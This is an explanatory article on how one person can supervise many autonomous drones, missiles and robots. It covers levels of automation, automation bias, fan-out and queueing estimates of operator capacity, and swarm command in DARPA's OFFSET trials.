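# Human supervision of many autonomous platforms: workload, automation bias and meaningful control

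## What does it mean to supervise many autonomous machines?

An autonomous platform is an uncrewed vehicle or weapon, in the air, on land or at sea, that can do much of a task on its own. A human supervisor sets its goals, watches what it does and steps in when something needs correcting. Increasingly, one person supervises many platforms at once. Armed forces want this for drones and missile defence, and companies want it for delivery drones and robotaxis. Most of the research comes from human factors, the study of how people perform when they work with machines, and much of it is decades older than the drones now in use.

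### From many people per drone to many drones per person

Drones still need people to operate them. Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, noted that the Predator and the Shadow, two drones that US forces relied on heavily at the time, each needed a crew of two. According to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist piece that The Straits Times ran in 2026, even a small drone can need up to six people unless it follows a pre-programmed path. The figure of six includes maintenance, so the comparison doesn't show that staffing needs have grown. For about twenty years, planners have wanted one person to control several drones instead.

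The simplest reason to have one person supervise many machines is a shortage of operators. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, described missions that called for more vehicles than there were operators, and said this was already a significant problem for Predator units. They proposed that operators use the idle time they have once a drone flies itself to supervise other drones. The US National Research Council had earlier complained, in *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983), that automation kept creating jobs with very high responsibility and very little to do. How many machines one person can look after depends heavily on whether idle time is really free, or is partly the time in which a careful operator keeps track of things.

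The staffing argument also applies to cost, because a taxi company that hires a remote driver for every driverless car still pays a driver's wage for each car.

Another reason for autonomy is that radio links can fail. A pilot who steers a drone by hand needs an unbroken connection, and in a war the enemy will try to jam it. A drone that can navigate by itself can keep going if the link is lost, but its supervisor can no longer reach it. Under the US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, if a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform lost its link, it was not to select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected.

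Speed is another reason to have people supervise machines rather than control each one directly. In the same directive, the department allowed weapons to select and engage targets under human supervision when defending crewed bases and vehicles against very fast or very large attacks, though the weapons could not select people as targets. Ukrainian troops make a similar case for attack drones. Pasika, a system from Sine Engineering, lets drones fly themselves to an area and circle there until the operator tells them what to strike. A National Guard operator quoted in The Straits Times credited it with stopping massed Russian assaults that might have been too quick for drones flown one at a time. This is one soldier's judgement of his own equipment, but it is plausible because the drones are already overhead when the assault starts.

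Cummings and colleagues pointed out that operators of multiple vehicles never work in isolation and belong to a larger team. The "one" in a one-to-twenty ratio is the person who makes the decisions, while other people still do work such as charging the batteries.

### Supervisory control and the levels of automation

Supervising many autonomous machines is a form of supervisory control. The standard account of it comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Selecting Metrics to Evaluate Human Supervisory Control Applications* (Pina, Donmez and Cummings, 2008) quotes his definition: one or more people are "intermittently programming and continually receiving information from a computer" that itself closes a control loop through sensors and effectors. Closing a loop means measuring what is happening, comparing it with the goal and correcting the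 difference, as an autopilot does when it holds an altitude. The person tells the autopilot which altitude to hold and then does something else. Supervising many machines depends on the programming being intermittent, because the person can then attend to other machines between instructions.

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) worked some of this out in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. An operator at the surface had to deal with murky water and delayed, noisy signals, so it made sense to let the machine work alone for short stretches. MIT engineers of the period were building a system that let an operator teach an arm to take a nut off a bolt, run the routine by pressing a button, and take over by pulling the control stick if it went wrong.

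Cummings and colleagues divide the work of controlling a drone into nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft in stable flight. The next is navigation, which covers routes, timing and no-fly zones. The outermost is the mission itself, interpreting what the sensors pick up and deciding how to respond. A person or an automated system must also check the health of each aircraft from time to time. The outer loops depend on the inner ones, so an operator who has to fly one aircraft by hand has little attention left for anything else, let alone for flying other aircraft. Cummings and colleagues blamed numerous Predator crashes on operators who got these priorities wrong or had too much to handle. In every study of multiple vehicles that they compared, the researchers had automated the innermost loop, often without mentioning it.

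Sheridan and Verplank proposed a ten-level scale for how much of the remaining work to hand over to the machines, and it is still the usual reference. The table follows a version by Cummings and colleagues that merges some of the levels.

| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Every decision and action |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Choosing and acting |
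| 3 | Offers a selection of options | Choosing and acting |
| 4–5 | Suggests one option and carries it out if the human agrees | Saying yes or no |
| 6 | Suggests one option and carries it out after a limited time | Stopping it before the time runs out |
| 7–10 | Decides and acts | No part in the decision |

The steps from 7 to 10 differ mainly in how much the computer reports to the human afterwards.

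A single number describes a real system only crudely, though. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can choose a different level of automation for each. For example, a drone's software might scan the ground, label an object as an enemy truck, request a person's permission to strike and then fly the attack. Automation is high at every stage except the decision, which the person must approve. Human control may be less firm than the system's place on the ten-level scale suggests, because the person is judging a truck that the software found and labelled, and may have little else to go on. Parasuraman and colleagues warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". In this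 case, the pilot used to search for targets and now checks what the software has found.

### Approval, veto and the loop

The levels that matter most for a person supervising many machines are those based on approval or veto. Under approval, which engineers also call management by consent, the machine proposes an action and waits until the human accepts it (levels 4 and 5). Under veto, or management by exception, the machine announces an action and carries it out unless the human stops it in time (level 6). If the supervisor is too busy or confused to respond, or is asleep, the machine carries out none of its planned actions under approval but all of them under veto.

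Public debate uses different terms. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, classified weapons by the human's role. A weapon with a human "in the loop" selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. A weapon with a human "on the loop" does both under the oversight of an operator who can override it. A weapon with a human "out of the loop" does both without human input.

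Approval is one way of being in the loop, and veto is one way of being on it, but the terms don't correspond exactly. A veto in the strict sense comes before the action. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) describes the operator of an on-the-loop weapon as able to "intervene and terminate engagements", which would include an operator who can only break off an attack that has already begun. A weapon supervised that way sits above level 6 on the ten-level scale because it doesn't wait for a possible veto before attacking.

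According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator input, including weapons that an operator can override. A missile battery that a campaigner's report describes as "on the loop" can therefore count as "autonomous" under the US definition. The US approach also emphasizes what people settle before launch. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) calls for enough testing to give confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time and an area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator.

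These labels don't indicate whether the human's involvement is effective. In its 2013 review, Human Rights Watch grouped some on-the-loop weapons with fully autonomous ones because it judged the supervision too limited to count. The debate over "meaningful human control" starts from this problem that a person at the console may not be in control. Under that disputed standard, human involvement must shape what a system does and support responsibility for it.

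### Twenty drones and one supervisor

Suppose one person supervises 20 drones. Each drone needs a decision about every ten minutes, and each decision takes 20 seconds. A typical decision might be whether the software has correctly identified a vehicle on camera as a truck. These numbers are invented, but they give a fixed example for testing arguments about real cases.

A person supervising many autonomous machines needs situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. With 20 drones, the supervisor has to know where each one is, what it has found and where it will be in a few minutes. This awareness is easy to lose. One reason a vehicle is left waiting for help, according to Nehme and Cummings, is that its operator has not realised it needs any.

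Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person, relative to that person's capacity. Pina and colleagues stress that differences in skill and strategy can give two people different workloads on identical tasks. For example, a veteran may comfortably supervise 20 drones that would overwhelm a recruit.

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output instead of checking it, so that the human adopts the machine's errors. It leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when the software labels a school bus as a truck and the supervisor approves the strike. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no warning, as when a drone drifts towards a no-fly zone, no alarm sounds, and nobody checks.

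People also rely on automation too little. Algorithm aversion is rejecting machine advice that is better than the alternative, as when a supervisor who has seen one bad label starts overruling good ones. It overlaps with the older idea of disuse, which Pina and colleagues take from earlier research and define as the failures that occur when people reject what automation can do. They tie both over-reliance and disuse to trust, so raising or lowering trust is not enough alone. The supervisor needs to trust the right recommendations, which is hard to do in 20 seconds with one camera picture.

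### Separate machines and swarms

The 20 drones may or may not have related tasks. If each has an unrelated task, the supervisor looks over the group, picks a drone, deals with it and moves on. Pina and colleagues treat this as the simplest case of controlling several platforms.

Supervision is harder when the platforms share a task and the human has to coordinate them. A decision about one drone may depend on what another has seen, and an order to one may have to be timed to fit an order to another, so the supervisor can't deal with each machine separately. Alternatively, the machines can coordinate among themselves. A swarm, in this sense, is many platforms that do this and that a person can command as a group. Pina and colleagues expected people and software to share the coordination in real systems, because missions are complex and nobody can program for every surprise.

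Swarms vary in how much their members coordinate. According to The Straits Times, the simplest only keep their members from all attacking the same target. Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile has been able to do this for more than 20 years. In a salvo, the first missile takes the highest-priority target, the second takes the next, and so on. The Russian V2U attack drone uses a similar system, with coloured wings that mark each drone's place in the queue. If a drone detects that the one ahead of it has missed, it takes over that target. If it only loses sight of the one ahead, it may jump the queue and lead its followers to do the same. Coordination can therefore spread one drone's mistake to others, which would not happen with 20 separate drones.

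More capable systems reassign work on their own. The American company Auterion says its Nemyx software lets drones attack targets in priority order and hands a lost drone's target to another. Swarmer, a Ukrainian firm, reportedly had its first success in September 2025, when one operator used a scout drone to find a target and two bomber drones attacked it automatically. Swarmer says it has since tested groups of up to 25. These are mostly makers' claims about their own products, and the swarm with a reported combat success had three drones. Some Ukrainian analysts expect mature swarms of tens of drones to take another two or three years, largely because the radio networks that let drones share data are hard to scale up.

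### Success, overload and error

A report that one person "successfully controlled" 20 drones could mean that the mission succeeded, that the supervisor was not overloaded, or that the supervisor caught the wrong decisions. People often confuse these, but any one of them can be true without the others.

If the software in the 20-drone case is nearly always right and the supervisor accepts whatever it proposes, the mission goes well and the supervisor is relaxed, but would miss even a serious software error. A more conscientious supervisor who studies every picture might catch most of the errors but fall behind, letting targets escape while drones wait for an answer. Which supervisor is better depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do, which the success rate and stress level don't measure.

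Researchers have not always kept the questions separate either. Pina and colleagues reviewed large experiments from their own MIT laboratory and found that they had measured mission results, reaction times and decision accuracy fairly consistently, but had neglected how people divided their attention. They also wrote that when a mission goes well despite high workload and low situation awareness, either the system is very robust or, more likely, something is wrong with the measurements. If the system is robust, that may be because the machines were performing well without the supervisor.

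Older estimates of how many vehicles one person can handle (the "fan-out") should be read with caution. Cummings and colleagues found that the studies they compared generally lacked measurable performance standards and relied on expert observers, who judged the operators' performance acceptable. An observer can see that a mission went smoothly, but to find out whether the supervisor would have stopped a wrong decision, an experimenter has to plant wrong recommendations and count how many get through.

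## How many separate machines can one person handle?

The number of drones one person can handle acceptably, called the fan-out, depends largely on how long each drone can operate unattended. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich proposed a simple method for estimating fan-out for ground robots, and researchers have since applied the method to drones.

### The fan-out formula

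The estimate needs two measurements. Neglect time (NT) is how long a drone performs acceptably without human attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the human needs to deal with one drone before turning to another. When the supervisor finishes with a drone, it runs by itself for the neglect time, and meanwhile the supervisor can deal with NT/IT others. Adding the first drone back in gives the fan-out (FO):

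FO = NT/IT + 1

In the 20-drone case, each drone needs 20 seconds of attention in every 600-second cycle, so its neglect time is 580 seconds. The formula gives 580/20 + 1 = 30 drones.

A fan-out of 30 drones is an upper limit that no real supervisor would reach. The supervisor would have to work every second of the ten minutes. Each drone would have to require help just as the supervisor finished with the one before, and the supervisor would have to notice immediately. The formula also assumes that the drones are identical and their tasks are unrelated. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) objected in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* that it ignores false alarms.

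### Three kinds of waiting

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argued that the formula also had to include the time vehicles spend waiting. People can solve only one complex problem at a time, so if two drones need help at once, one waits in a queue. The drone being helped waits too, while the supervisor works out what is wrong and what to do. A drone may also wait because the supervisor hasn't realised it needs help, which Cummings and Mitchell call a loss of situation awareness. This last wait can run from seconds to minutes.

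Their revised formula is:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

Wait time (WT) is the sum of waits in the queue and waits caused by lost situation awareness. It excludes the wait during an interaction because interaction time (IT) already includes it.

If each drone in the example also waits 30 seconds per cycle, the formula gives 580/50 + 1 = 12.6, so one person can handle 12 drones instead of 30.

A supervisor with 12 drones would be busy less than 40% of the time, but the formula counts the time drones spend waiting as if the supervisor had spent it working, because a waiting drone is already performing below standard. This is algebraically equivalent to asking how many drones a person can supervise if, on average, only one at a time is waiting or getting help. That standard might make sense for armed drones, but a delivery company might not mind if three of its drones hovered for a minute. Cummings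 and Mitchell present the result as a more conservative upper limit, not as a prediction of exactly how many vehicles someone could control.

### An experiment with four drones

To measure these waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Nine were officer cadets or serving officers and nine had pilot experience, but none had operational experience with drones. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each person did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required replanning and one with 13. The drones started with planned routes and targets. The participants had to steer them around new threats, get them to their targets on time and answer a simulated commander's questions by text.

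Cummings and Mitchell divided the participants into four groups of three and gave each group different software:

- a table of times and targets, with a note of the next action due
- the same information as a colour-coded timeline
- the timeline, with warnings of busy periods ahead and recommendations for avoiding them
- the timeline, with software that armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds

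Waiting averaged 81.5 seconds during interactions, 35 seconds in the queue and 263.7 seconds because of lost situation awareness. Lost situation awareness accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Typically, a participant forgot to fire on a target and left the drone circling, or let a drone fly into a threat area without trying to redirect it.

When Cummings and Mitchell put the waiting times from the harder session into the formula, the predicted capacity fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The veto group had the 36% drop. Drones in that group still had to wait for someone to notice when they needed a new route, even though the software armed and fired by itself, which should have left few reasons to wait.

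Participants who received recommendations spent their spare moments trying to perfect the schedule. Accepting a recommendation removed one conflict but sometimes created another, which gave them something else to fix. Meanwhile they neglected drones that needed help immediately, and long queues built up late in the session. This result surprised Cummings and Mitchell most, as they had expected constant involvement to keep these participants relatively aware of their drones. Their companion paper, *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, attributes the neglect partly to a feature that let participants request later target times. The feature was supposed to help them spread out their work, but they became fixated on it.

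With only three people per group, these percentages could easily change in a larger experiment, and Cummings and Mitchell warned against generalising. They counted time as lost awareness whenever a drone had a problem and the participant wasn't doing anything, although someone who was looking at the screen and thinking would have appeared the same. The drone was waiting in either case, so the total delay is more reliable than its cause. They also couldn't separate out the time people need to reorient themselves after switching between drones, so the interaction time includes it.

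### The supervisor as a queue

The worked example assumed a 30-second wait. In practice, the wait depends on the number of drones, and queueing theory can estimate it. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a queueing model that follows tasks through the system so that designers can track the workload.

The simplest version treats the supervisor like the only cashier in a shop. Twenty drones that each need 20 seconds create 400 seconds of work in every 600, so the supervisor is busy 67% of the time. A third of the time is free, which sounds comfortable. But requests don't arrive at even intervals, and the free time in a quiet minute is no help to the drones that all ask in the next one. In the standard model for random arrivals, known as M/M/1, the average wait before the supervisor starts on a request is:

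wait = decision time × busy share/(1 − busy share)

For 20 drones this is 20 × 0.67/0.33, or 40 seconds. The average drone waits twice as long as its decision takes, and about a quarter of requests wait for more than a minute. The wait rises steeply as the supervisor's free time runs out:

| Drones | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 10 seconds |
| 15 | 50% | 20 seconds |
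| 20 | 67% | 40 seconds |
| 25 | 83% | 100 seconds |
| 29 | 97% | 580 seconds |

With 30 drones, the number the original fan-out formula allows, the average wait in this model's queue grows without limit.

The model assumes that requests arrive independently at a constant average rate, and that most decisions are short while a few are very long. It also assumes that requests never expire and that one supervisor takes them in order, notices each one immediately, never tires and never needs time to reorient. Some of these assumptions are too pessimistic. If every decision took exactly 20 seconds, the average wait would be 20 seconds instead of 40. A real queue also can't grow without limit, because a drone that is already waiting doesn't send another request.

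The assumption that requests are independent is much too optimistic, because jamming or a sudden change in the weather can affect every drone at once. If all 20 send requests at the same time, the last one waits for 19 decisions, or 380 seconds. The supervisor's average workload over an hour might barely change, but several targets could be gone before the supervisor reached those requests. With a veto deadline, any drone whose request was still waiting when the deadline passed would act without review.

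People also start to perform worse before they run out of time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example, the supervisor reaches that point with 21 drones.

### Redirecting missiles in flight

Cummings and Guerlain (2007) ran one of the experiments behind the 70% figure. It simulated the Tactical Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile that an operator can send to a new target after launch. Cummings (2004) describes the set-up in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*. The participants, 42 Navy personnel, watched the missiles on a map. When a new order came in, they chose a missile to redirect, using a table of those that could still change course. Between these decisions, they answered text messages, such as a question about how many missiles would have hit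 their targets by a certain time.

The simulation gave participants 8, 12 or 16 missiles. With 16, they performed significantly worse on three objective measures and had significantly worse situation awareness. Cummings and Guerlain compared this to air traffic control, where controllers show a similar decline when handling 17 aircraft rather than 10 or 11. Performance on this task therefore broke down at some number between 13 and 16. Participants could handle so many missiles because the missiles flew themselves and already had targets, so participants only had to step in when the plan changed.

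The text messages made the job harder than necessary. Cummings had repeatedly told participants that messages were their lowest priority, but many answered all of them before turning to an urgent missile. Participants who were still answering messages ten seconds after an alert, whom she classed as fixated, tended to score lower overall. The correlation was moderate (about 0.3), and she called the analysis exploratory because it wasn't part of the original design. The result still suggests that a fan-out measured without such interruptions would be too high for a real control room.

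### Why the estimates range from 1 to 15

In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, Cummings and colleagues collected the largest number of vehicles one person had effectively controlled in each of several studies. These numbers range from 1 to 12. The last two rows of the table come from *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (2016), for which Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues worked with experienced military drone operators.

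| Simulated task | What the human mainly did | Vehicles per person |
|---|---|---|
| Small drones, little automation | Navigated and ran the sensors | 1 |
| Small drones with an autopilot or automatic alerts | Did the part that the software did not | 2 |
| Drones whose software proposes plans | Approved or rejected the plans | 4 |
| Drones attacking air defences | Replanned and managed the weapons | 5 |
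| Search munitions that coordinate themselves | Set overall goals | 8 |
| Air traffic control | Kept aircraft safely apart, with automated help | 11 |
| Tomahawk missiles | Chose which ones to redirect | 12 |
| Military drones, full missions | Managed missions and sensors | 3 |
| Military drones, health checks only | Watched for technical faults | 15 |

Much of the spread comes from differences in how much the machines do for themselves. The figures of 8, 11 and 12 all come from studies in which software handled the navigation, either on its own or unless the human vetoed it. Operators could reach these numbers while still making mission decisions, as the Tomahawk operators did when they approved each one. The pattern is rough, because Cummings and colleagues estimated the levels of automation afterwards, for studies designed to answer other questions.

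The task matters at least as much. In the first of their studies, Porat and colleagues had five operators, each with four to seven years' experience, check the health of five drones. An operator using a paper checklist took about five minutes to check one drone. The researchers concluded that, with better displays and moderate automation, one experienced operator could monitor the health of up to 15. When the job also included running the missions and the cameras, the limit was three, so a company could truthfully advertise either number.

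The totals are also of little use when vehicles affect one another. In the experiment reported in *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, participants managed fairly well with three drones and found it harder with more than six, mainly because the drones interacted in so many ways. The number of pairs rises from 3 with three drones to 15 with six and 190 with twenty. The fan-out formula leaves out these interactions because it treats tasks as unrelated. It also doesn't apply when someone commands many machines as a single group, as in a field trial with 100 robots.

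Finally, the answer depends on what counts as good enough performance. Cummings and colleagues describe a model that put a cost on fuel, missed targets and delays caused by the operator. By this standard, the best number of attack drones was two to four, and performance became significantly worse beyond about five. The most cost-effective number was lower than the largest number one person could keep running. The experiments differ in so many ways that *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* calls comparisons across studies "often complicated and inaccurate".

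### Is fan-out a fixed human limit?

Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, provide good evidence against a fixed limit of three to six machines per person, the range in which several of the estimates fall. Their 12 participants supervised teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots, which had eight minutes to carry objects out of a maze before it blew up. To pick up each object, the participant had to find a city on a map, which stood in for identifying something on a camera. Participants scored a point for each object carried out and lost one for each robot still inside at the end.

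Participants collected more objects as the team grew to six robots, but no more with eight than with six. They also lost more robots with six or eight than with two or four. The best team size was therefore between four and six.

Crandall and Cummings then checked whether they could have predicted this from the timings. The original formula gave a higher fan-out for each larger team, though team size shouldn't matter if fan-out is a fixed property of people and their robots. Interaction time differed by only about 2 seconds between two and eight robots, while neglect time rose dramatically. People with two robots had little to do, so they kept adjusting routes, and each adjustment ended a period of neglect early. Those with eight sent the robots deeper into the maze and left them alone. Neglect time therefore depended partly on how much the supervisor had to do, as well as on the robots'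 autonomy.

Other methods also failed to predict the peak reliably. The calculation Olsen and Wood proposed in *Fan-out*, based on how long robots stay active, again gave higher estimates for larger teams. Adding wait times, as Cummings and Mitchell had, made the estimates much more consistent but too low. The method in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) uses the robots' performance as well as the timings. It predicted a peak of three robots using data from most of the team sizes, and five using data from the team of six.

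So the objection that there is no fixed human fan-out is right. The number belongs to a particular combination of people, machines, software and task, and it can change when any of them does. That is also why Crandall and Cummings recommended three sets of measurements:

- interaction efficiency, which covers how long the human spends with a machine and how much it improves as a result
- neglect efficiency, which covers how well a machine does when left alone
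- attention allocation efficiency, which covers how well the human chooses which machine to help next

The original formula leaves out the choice of machine, but in the maze people made worse choices as the team grew. Crandall and Cummings built a computer simulation that included all three, and it followed the overall trend in the results. It was least accurate when they used data from two robots to predict results for many more.

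People are also poor judges of their own limits. *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall and Cummings, 2008) describes a study with 64 participants in the same kind of maze, where scores again peaked at four to six vehicles. Participants with eight could have left two outside. Some did, but the average participant sent more than six into the maze in the first minute. In the last minute, participants rushed to get vehicles out, often too late. Supervisors who can choose how many drones to take on may therefore take on too many.

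Even if one person can supervise a certain number of machines, it doesn't follow that they should have to. Porat and colleagues quote Hancock and colleagues, who argued in 2007 that successful control of several drones shows "what design can do, not what design should do".

Fan-out is still useful for comparing designs, as long as the people, the task and the standard of performance stay the same. In the 20-drone example with 30 seconds of waiting, a better display that cut the time needed for each decision from 20 seconds to 10 would raise the limit given by the revised formula from 12 drones to 15. A better alarm that instead cut the waiting from 30 seconds to 10 would raise it to 20. The exact numbers don't mean much, but the comparison suggests that the designer should work on the alarm first. Crandall and Cummings used a more elaborate model in the same way in their 2008 report. They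 built it from observations of one version of their system, and it predicted reasonably well how changes to the display and the vehicles' autonomy would affect results.

*Dynamic Operator Overload* adapted fan-out for real-time use during missions. Its model combined changing time pressures with a record of where the operator was looking, and predicted when the operator was about to let a drone suffer damage in a hazard area. Alerts triggered by these predictions halved the rate of damage compared with having no alerts.

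## Does commanding a swarm as a group lift the limit?

Fan-out estimates count the time a person spends on each machine, so they always reach a limit. With a group command, the person sets a task, an area or a tactic for many platforms at once, and software decides which platform does what. If an order takes no longer for 100 drones than for 20, giving orders no longer limits the size of the swarm. But some of the supervisor's other work still grows with every drone.

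### How a group command works

In its OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested swarms of small drones and ground robots in mock towns. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, describe one team's system. The supervisor, called the swarm commander, wore a virtual reality headset showing a three-dimensional model of the town. To have a building searched, the commander could point at it and choose a tactic called Surveil. Central software then picked nearby vehicles with the right cameras, and each vehicle planned its own route. If a drone's battery ran low, another could take its place without the commander doing anything.

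The team also prepared mission plans in advance, which grouped many tactics into phases that the commander started with a signal. In an interview for Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams compares the tactics to prepared plays in American football, which the quarterback picks and adjusts to conditions on the field. The commander could still choose individual vehicles for a tactic, which gave more control but took longer.

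Some tasks benefit from both kinds of command. *Mixed-Granularity Human-Swarm Interaction* (2019) reports a user study of a touchscreen app for moving an object with a group of real robots. People needed fewer commands when they could direct the object as well as the robots. The advantage depends on the task, though. Moving an object keeps the robots together, and the paper warns that commands about the environment might not scale well when many robots have to spread out through a cluttered space.

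### Which parts of the work grow

Computer scientists ask how much longer a calculation takes as its input grows, and researchers have asked the same about a swarm's operator. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) takes this idea of "command complexity" from Michael Lewis and colleagues, who tied an operator's total effort to the number of decisions and actions a task needs. Kolling, Walker and colleagues (2016), in *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, likewise introduce the operator's job through the mental complexity of the tasks. The effort can grow in different ways:

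- It stays constant if one order covers the whole swarm, whatever its size.
- It grows in proportion to the number of robots if each needs separate attention. Sycara (2016), a co-author of the survey, associates this pattern with robots that act independently of one another.
- It grows faster than the number of robots if they depend on one another and the human has to coordinate them.

To see how quickly these diverge, suppose that in every ten minutes a supervisor spends 60 seconds on a group order, 20 seconds on a decision for each drone, or 2 seconds checking each pair of drones for conflicts. A swarm of n drones has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The 20-second decision comes from the earlier example, and the other timings are invented.

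| Drones | One group order | One decision per drone | One check per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 seconds | 200 seconds | 90 seconds |
| 20 | 60 seconds | 400 seconds | 380 seconds |
| 40 | 60 seconds | 800 seconds | 1,560 seconds |
| 100 | 60 seconds | 2,000 seconds | 9,900 seconds |

The supervisor has only 600 seconds. If software keeps the drones apart, the supervisor no longer has to check each pair of drones, and a single order to search an area replaces 100 separate sets of directions. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* adds the condition that the operator must be able to rely on the automation.

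Commanding a swarm as a group lets one person give orders to more drones, but it doesn't remove decisions that differ from drone to drone, such as judging what each one finds. If 100 drones each find something every ten minutes that takes a person 20 seconds to judge, the judgements alone would keep more than three people busy full-time, even if a single order sent out all the drones.

### When it is better to wait

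The fan-out formula assumes that a machine does worse the longer a person leaves it alone. Sycara points out that a swarm can do better if the person delays an order, an effect called neglect benevolence. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) introduced the term in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* to describe how an operator may need to let a swarm stabilise before giving it a new command.

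In many swarms, each drone adjusts to its neighbours, so the group takes time to settle after an order. Suppose 20 drones are flying through a gap between two buildings. Ten are through when the supervisor orders all of them to search a street on the near side. The ten in front turn round and meet the ten behind. The drones then have to avoid one another in a narrow space, and the group may split. If the supervisor had waited half a minute, the drones could have turned back together.

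Walker and colleagues found evidence of this effect in a task where people used a swarm to search for targets. Operators exploited it with two strategies, which were equally successful. Communication delays made the swarm harder to control, but a display that predicted its behaviour helped remove the problem.

*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) formally defined the effect and proved that it exists in a class of linear dynamical systems, a standard mathematical model of how something changes over time. It also gave a way to calculate the best moment for an order. The researchers thought software should help with the timing, because people have limited ability to estimate it. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) found that people could learn to approximate the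 best timing when changing a swarm's shape. Displays helped if they showed the quantities the robots had to agree on.

A supervisor who doesn't understand the swarm's behaviour may think it has a fault when it is still settling. Intervening then creates more disorder, which makes more intervention seem necessary. But waiting is also a mistake if the swarm does have a fault.

### One commander and a hundred robots

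Adams and colleagues answer yes to the question in their title. Their evidence comes from the last OFFSET exercise, in November 2021, at a training town on Fort Campbell, a US Army base. Two people took turns as commander. Both had been on the project since 2017 and had helped develop the system. Shifts lasted 1 to 3.5 hours, and the researchers collected data during twelve of them.

Only the commander gave orders to the swarm, but another team member told the commander which plans and tactics to issue. Others changed batteries and watched for safety problems in the field.

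The hundred robots included simulated vehicles, and only some of the robots moved at any one time. On 16 November, when DARPA had invited visitors to watch, the team had 91 physical vehicles available. The commander sent out 74 of them in the first 35 minutes, many more than once. The number active fell steeply after the launch because simulated enemies and explosives disabled many of them. After the visitors left, the team added 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles. The next day, more than 100 vehicles had tasks at the same time, but all of them were simulated.

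Adams says in the interview that the team deployed over a hundred vehicles simultaneously. But in the shifts the paper describes in detail, a single commander reached that number only with the help of simulation. On 18 November the team placed 140 physical vehicles in the launch area, and two commanders sharing the work deployed 110 different vehicles.

The researchers estimated workload using a chest strap that measured heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone for speech, and a noise meter. Neural networks trained on earlier experiments converted the measurements into scores for mental, physical, listening and speaking workload. The researchers combined these with a visual workload score to get an overall estimate every five seconds. An estimate of 60 or more out of 100 counted as overload.

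The visual score is the weakest part. Adams and colleagues couldn't use their eye tracker with the headset, so they used an average from a model of one person supervising one large drone. They expected vision to be a primary part of the commander's workload, but a fixed average can't rise when there is more to watch. Other errors push the estimates up. Stress raises heart and breathing rates, which the algorithm sometimes classified as hard physical work.

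Of the 12,181 usable estimates, 377 were in overload. That is 3.1%, so the often-quoted figure of 3% is right. (The paper prints 3.19%, apparently because it divided by the number of normal estimates instead of the total.) In time, it comes to about 31 minutes out of 17 hours. The average conceals large differences between shifts:

| Shift | Vehicles available | Share of estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|
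| 11 November, 15:00, indoors | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 11 November, 16:30, indoors | 26 simulated | 0% |
| 13 November | 74 physical, 20 simulated | 2.2% |
| 16 November, visitors' day | 91 physical, 30 simulated | 7.7% |
| 18 November, 13:30, two commanders | 140 physical, 50 simulated | 0% for the one measured |

The number of robots was evidently a poor guide to the commander's workload. The share was 16.2% during the first 35 minutes of the visitors' day, but the shift with the highest share overall used only 26 simulated vehicles, in a hotel conference room.

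The commanders' activities explain the peaks better. Starting a mission plan took much less effort than composing new tactics, especially if the commander picked the vehicles one by one. After a launch, the commander usually waited for vehicles that had blocked one another to get clear on their own. On the visitors' day, the commander intervened earlier to get the swarm moving across the town, and was overloaded within five minutes. This resembles the mistake of intervening before a swarm has settled, although the researchers didn't test whether waiting would have worked better.

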